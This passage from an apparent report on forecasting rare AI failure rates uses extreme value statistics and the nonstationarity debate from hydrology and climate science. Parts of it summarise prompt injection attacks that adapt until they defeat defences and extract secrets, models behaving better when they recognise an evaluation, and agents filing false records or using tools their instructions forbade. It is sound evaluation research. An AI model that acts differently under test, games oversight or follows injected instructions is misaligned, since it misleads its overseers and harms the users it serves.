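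The log should record the circumstances of each run, the agent's prompt and environment, and whose messages and files the agent read. Without this, the evaluator can't tell whether a failure spread between agents or had a common cause. Cutting off messages between agents would stop failures from spreading through them, but it wouldn't prevent failures caused by a broken tool that every agent uses.

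No published study appears to have estimated θ for language model agents. Vaid's networks come close to providing an estimate, but they started with a planted cheater. Anthropic ran a test with three conflicting agents 120 times per model, the kind of repetition an estimate needs, but reported how the conflicts ended rather than how failures clustered. *World Model Science* (2026) found that errors by long-running agents came in larger bursts than independent errors with the same average rate would. This is evidence of clustering within runs, which an evaluator can account for by counting each run once.

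The number of agents in the test also matters, because a cluster can't be larger than its environment. An evaluator could compare environments of 10, 50 and 250 agents. If the average cluster stops growing as the environments get larger, R is probably below 1 and the estimate may apply to bigger deployments. If it keeps growing in proportion to the number of agents, even a precise estimate from 250 agents would be little help in predicting how large an incident could become among 100,000.

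## Whether the test period resembles the deployment period

Even a test with as many agents as the deployment can mislead if conditions change after it ends. Extrapolation normally assumes that the process producing failures stays the same over time (stationarity). Hydrologists have argued for nearly twenty years about whether this is reasonable for rivers, which mostly change over decades. A deployed AI system can change within weeks if its developer updates the model or an attacker finds a better method.

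### Letting the tail change

A tail model can allow for change if its parameters depend on the date, or on a measured quantity that affects the risk, such as the length of the task. In a peaks-over-threshold model, the chance that a run at time t scores above x becomes

P(Y > x) = ζ(t)[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ(t)]^(−1/ξ),

where ζ(t) is the share of runs above the threshold u at that time and σ(t) is the scale. The evaluator might assume that ln σ(t) = a + bt, for example, and estimate a and b from the dated excesses. Analysts often keep the shape ξ constant, since it is hard enough to estimate once.

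A small change in the scale, σ, can greatly change the failure rate. In the earlier example of 2,000 agent runs, an exponential tail with a σ of 1 gave 17 failures in a million runs. Raising σ to 1.2 gives 64, nearly four times as many, while doubling ζ only doubles the number. With 100 excesses, the standard error of σ is about 10% even if the evaluator knows the shape, so a second test of the same size could easily miss the change.

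### Return periods when the rate changes

Suppose a developer expects one failure in the first month of deployment, and the expected number then doubles every month. The total for the year is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095,

and half of these failures come in the last month. Multiplying the first month's figure by 12 would give a forecast of 12. Knowing that the number is rising isn't enough for a good forecast either, because growth of 50% a month instead of 100% would give a total of only 257.

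If failures double only because people use the system twice as much, the failure rate per run is constant. A forecast based on the number of runs then remains correct, and the developer only has to predict usage. If each run is becoming riskier, basing the forecast on runs instead of time doesn't correct it.

With a constant rate, the return period is both the average wait for a failure and the exposure in which one failure is expected. These two definitions give different answers when the rate changes. Suppose that a more serious failure has an expected count of 0.001 in the first month, which also doubles every month. At the first month's rate, the return period would be 1,000 months, or 83 years. The expected waiting time, in the form given by Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, is

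T = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …,

where pⱼ is the chance of a failure in month j. Each term is the chance of getting through one more month without a failure. Here T is 9.6 months, while the expected number of failures reaches one after almost exactly ten months.

*Design Life Level* (Rootzén and Katz, 2013) objects to both definitions. The expected waiting time depends on what happens after the period that matters. If growth in the example stopped after six months, the expected wait would rise from 9.6 months to 36, although the risk during those six months would be the same. The paper's own example is a dyke planned to be in service from 2015 to 2064. The average wait for a flood of 11.5 metres is 251 years if the water keeps rising after 2064 and 788 years if it stops. Under the other definition, the chance of at least one failure during the period in which one is expected is about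 63%, which is far too high for a catastrophe.

They propose that engineers instead choose a period and an acceptable chance of failure during it, then work out how high to build. For a 5% chance of flooding between 2015 and 2064, the dyke in their example has to withstand 11.5 metres, compared with 10.9 metres if the engineer assumed that the conditions of 2015 would last. An AI evaluator can't adjust a design in the same way, but can report the chance of at least one failure over a stated period, as in this table for the more serious failure.

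| Period from release | Constant rate | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 6 months | 0.6% | 6% |
| 9 months | 0.9% | 40% |
| 12 months | 1.2% | 98% |

A single figure for the whole period can hide how much the risk varies within it. Rootzén and Katz therefore also suggest limiting the chance of failure in the riskiest year. TU Delft's *Return Period Under the Nonstationary Assumption* describes a related measure, the effective return level, which adjusts the return level as conditions change. An AI developer could similarly publish a failure rate for each month.

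### The stationarity dispute in hydrology

In *Stationarity is dead* (2008), Milly, Betancourt and colleagues argued against the assumption behind most water engineering, that natural systems "fluctuate within an unchanging envelope of variability". If the climate is changing, a dam designed from the past century's floods may be too small for the next century's.

Serinaldi and Kilsby replied in *Stationarity is undead* (2015) that a model with a trend can add more uncertainty than it removes. Such a model requires the trend to hold for a structure's whole future life. They think it is reasonable to assume this if engineers have identified a definite mechanism behind the change. If engineers have only fitted a curve to a short record, the choice of curve becomes another source of error, and Serinaldi and Kilsby prefer a stationary model with an honest statement of its uncertainty. Koutsoyiannis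 and Montanari make a similar distinction in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal* (2015). They argue that an engineer who knows how a city has spread across a river basin should include that in the model but treat unknown changes as random variation.

Allowing for a trend can make a forecast much less certain. Suppose a one-month test finds 40 failures. If the rate is constant, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 16%. If the rate may be growing or shrinking by a steady percentage, the evaluator has to estimate that percentage from the dates of the same 40 failures, and the standard error of the monthly growth is a factor of about 1.7. A forecast is then uncertain by a factor of 1.8 for the next month and about 700 for the twelfth month after the test.

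*Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* tested the competing models on 1,250 US records of yearly peak river flows, fitting them to the first half of each record and comparing their predictions with the second half. Stationary models did best overall, and extending the fitted trend into the future was rarely the best choice. But for rivers whose basins had physically changed, for example through human activity, the best method by a wide margin was to fit a trend to the first half and hold its final values constant through the second.

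Much of the change in AI deployments is like a known alteration to a river basin. Developers know when they released a new model or gave an agent a new tool, so they can estimate the failure rate under the latest conditions without guessing at a trend. Attackers' growing skill is more like an uncertain climate trend, because nobody knows how fast it will keep growing. Calvani and Perona show that when a trend is slow enough, the ordinary return-period formula remains accurate to within about 5% in the best cases they tested. A failure rate that doubles every month changes far too quickly for that result to apply.

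### The 2021 heatwave

A model can include the right trend and still fail badly. In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the US and Canada broke temperature records by several degrees and caused an estimated 619 deaths in British Columbia alone. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (2022), Philip, Kew and colleagues studied the temperature on the hottest day of each year, averaged over an area that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. They fitted an extreme value distribution to the years before 2021, with a location that rose with the global average temperature and a constant scale and shape.

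The fit described the earlier years very well. Its shape parameter ξ was about −0.4, which implies an upper limit, and after allowing for warming, that limit was 35.5 ± 1.3°C. In 2021 the temperature reached 39.7°C, which was impossible according to the model.

The researchers then tried two other fits. When they allowed only distributions under which the 2021 temperature was possible, ξ rose to about −0.2 and the return period was at least 10,000 years. When they included the 2021 temperature in the data, the return period fell to about 1,000 years, with a lower limit of 100. They found none of the three approaches fully satisfying and used the third. All three accounted for warming, so most of the disagreement came from the shape of the tail and how to treat the 2021 temperature.

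The heatwave may have been bad luck. Philip and colleagues estimate that the world's land contains about 60 regions as large as the one affected, so a 1,000-year heatwave should hit one of them about every 15 years. Similarly, a developer who tracks 60 kinds of failure should expect one to exceed a well-calibrated limit occasionally. Alternatively, several conditions may have reinforced one another and produced a kind of heatwave that wasn't in the record. The trend would then not have applied to this heatwave, even though it was right for ordinary ones. In the same way, a tail fitted to ordinary queries can miss failures caused by a hidden trigger.

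Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, got a better result by combining the records of 438 weather stations and adding measures of drought, greenhouse gases and El Niño. Without using any data from 2021, they estimated an upper limit for each station, and at more than 96% of stations the limit was above the observed temperature. This supports pooling related records, but they designed the model after simpler ones had failed, so it was not a true forecast. The result also shows only that the model allowed for such heat, which is a much weaker success than estimating its probability correctly. They also note that weather centres predicted the heat well several days ahead. Forecasters could see the conditions forming, but a model of yearly extremes cannot use that information.

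### New models, instructions and tools

Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence on how failure rates change in a real AI deployment. Rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, but the categories that changed most varied more between models, so the largest jumps came with new models. A developer who looks for changes only when a new model is released would miss much of the ordinary variation, and averaging over several months could leave them unprepared for a jump.

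Controlled experiments show that changing instructions or tools can substantially change how often the same model fails. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, tested seven open-weight models in about 39,000 runs. In one task, the models had to fill in records, such as tax forms, from a fixed set of facts. Adding an internal reporting rule that conflicted with the facts raised the average share of false or misleading records from 1.2% to 24.8%. If one business in ten added such a rule to its instructions, the overall rate would roughly triple, to 3.6%.

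In another task, agents had a normal tool and a risky one that their instructions warned against. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario, they used the risky tool more often when the normal one had failed permanently than when it recovered after a retry. A long outage after release could therefore raise the failure rate above any measured in a test where the tools always worked. Statements that only raised the stakes had no consistent effect. Because the researchers built these situations deliberately, their figures measure how sensitive the models are to such changes but not how often the changes occur in practice.

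Tasks are also likely to get longer. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, have risen quickly, and people will probably assign longer tasks as agents become able to finish them. Failure rates from short test runs may then stop being a good guide to failure rates in deployment.

### Users and attackers who adapt

Attackers adapt to defences, so the success rate of last month's attacks can be a poor guide to next month's, even if the model and the number of attackers stay the same.

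*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compared fixed and adapted attacks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. One defence, Spotlighting, marks the trusted text, and another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%. When an automated search adapted the attacks to each defence, more than 95% succeeded. Human participants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

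Suppose one query in 10,000 is an attack. If the attacks' success rate rises from 1% to 95%, the rate of failures they cause rises from one in a million queries to about one in 10,500. A test of fixed attacks would miss this increase however many times the evaluator repeated it.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their default safety settings, revealed all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later. A test that stopped after a few rounds could have recorded no failures.

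The only successful defence was ordinary software that checked the model's answers before delivering them. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, that puts this attacker's success rate below 0.02%, but a different attacker might try to disguise a secret so that the filter doesn't recognise it. Evaluators can at least test with adaptive attackers and report the success rate by round. This would show how quickly a defence weakens under one kind of attack, which is more informative than a single average.

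Much less evidence exists about ordinary users, who may find new uses for a system as they learn what it can do. Changes in users' requests caused only modest errors in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, but those forecasts covered a move from one chat model to a similar one. The errors may be larger when an agent becomes able to do a new kind of work.

### Models that behave differently in tests

Some differences between test and deployment are present from the first day, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

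In *HarvestBench* (2026), a game in which agents can pay to avoid killing animals, a Claude Sonnet model killed 19% of the animals under the normal instructions and 10% when researchers told it that it was being evaluated. A smaller model, Claude Haiku, showed no significant change. Telling the models that animal treatment would count towards the score evidently had a much larger effect, as both then killed fewer than 1%. A forecast based on those scored runs would be at least 19 times too low for Sonnet under the normal instructions.

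Qi and colleagues found weaker effects. Telling models about the evaluation tended to reduce false records and the use of risky tools, and to lower scores on questions about hazardous knowledge relative to scores on harmless questions. Those lower scores may make a model seem less dangerous than it is, so recognising a test can distort estimates of a model's abilities as well as its behaviour.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), like OpenAI, compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real traffic, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) give this warning some support in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They looked for a pattern in the activations of six open models that distinguishes test prompts from real conversations. In every model's best layer, the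 pattern ranked a test prompt as more test-like than a real one over 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the pattern barely predicted which answers did. The pattern may partly reflect differences in style between test questions and casual chats, so it doesn't prove that the models knew they were being tested.

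If a model often mentions being tested, that can be a reason to distrust the test. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment for this reason.

Recognition could also make a clean record nearly worthless. Suppose a model recognises a share d of its test runs and never misbehaves in those. Only n(1 − d) of the n runs then provide evidence about deployment, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of

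p ≈ 3/[n(1 − d)].

For 10,000 clean runs, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3% if the model recognises 90% of the runs as tests, and to 3% if it recognises 99%. These figures assume that recognised runs provide no evidence about deployment, which is pessimistic, since the models in the experiments above usually behaved only somewhat better when they could tell they were being tested. Under that assumption, restoring the 0.03% bound with the same test would take 10 times as many clean runs at 90% recognition and 100 times as many at 99%.

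### Forecasts with an expiry date

If conditions may change, the simplest precaution is to forecast less far ahead. A developer who makes a new forecast every month can avoid extrapolations as uncertain as the twelve-month one in the 40-failure example. OpenAI similarly makes new forecasts for successive releases, but it hasn't published a test of whether monthly forecasts would do better.

New forecasts help only if the data behind them are recent. Suppose there are 100, 200 and 400 failures in three successive months, and 800 in the fourth. Averaging the first three months gives a forecast of 233 for the fourth, while using only the third month gives 400. Both are too low, but the second is closer. However, using only recent data makes the sample smaller, which matters most for rare failures. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from a wide window and later concluded that using only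 the most recent ones might have been better. They didn't test this, but a developer could by repeating the river experiment on its own logs. It would fit a constant rate, a trend and the latest rate to the first half of a deployment, then compare each with the second half.

Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the tail as high scores arrive from real traffic, but this also remains untested. The developer would have to score real queries continuously, including the harmless ones, and keep the scoring method the same. Otherwise, a change in the scores might come from the scoring method rather than the traffic.

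Between forecasts, an alarm can detect a sudden change. Suppose a monitor normally finds two minor failures a week, and the developer investigates whenever it finds seven or more. If nothing changes, a false alarm will occur about once every four years. If the rate jumps to ten a week, there is an 87% chance of an alarm in the first week. But if it only doubles to four, the alarm will take nine weeks on average. Factories often use a cumulative sum to detect smaller changes sooner. Each week the developer adds that week's failures minus a reference value, such as three, to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. The alarm goes off when the total passes a fixed limit.

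Developers already monitor deployed models, but no published study appears to have measured how quickly this monitoring would detect a change in a language model's rate of serious failures. Changes are hardest to detect for the rarest failures. If a catastrophe goes from once in a century to once in a decade, the failure count will probably stay at zero for years. The developer would have to watch milder failures or the mix of requests instead, and hope that these change along with the serious risk.

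An expiry date would limit how long anyone relies on a forecast. Suppose a developer accepts a 5% chance of the serious failure whose expected count starts at 0.001 a month. The chance would reach 5% after 51 months if the rate stayed constant, but in less than six months if the rate doubled every month. The developer could base the assumed growth on the fastest increase in earlier deployments, or choose a higher figure.

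A forecast needs conditions as well as a date, because a new tool can make it obsolete the day after publication. A usable forecast might be that the chance of a given failure is at most 5% over the next three months, for one version of the model with a fixed set of tools and up to 10 million runs of no more than four hours each. It would no longer apply as soon as any of these conditions changed. No published failure-rate forecast for a language model appears to have included such conditions, although a developer could add them without new statistical methods.
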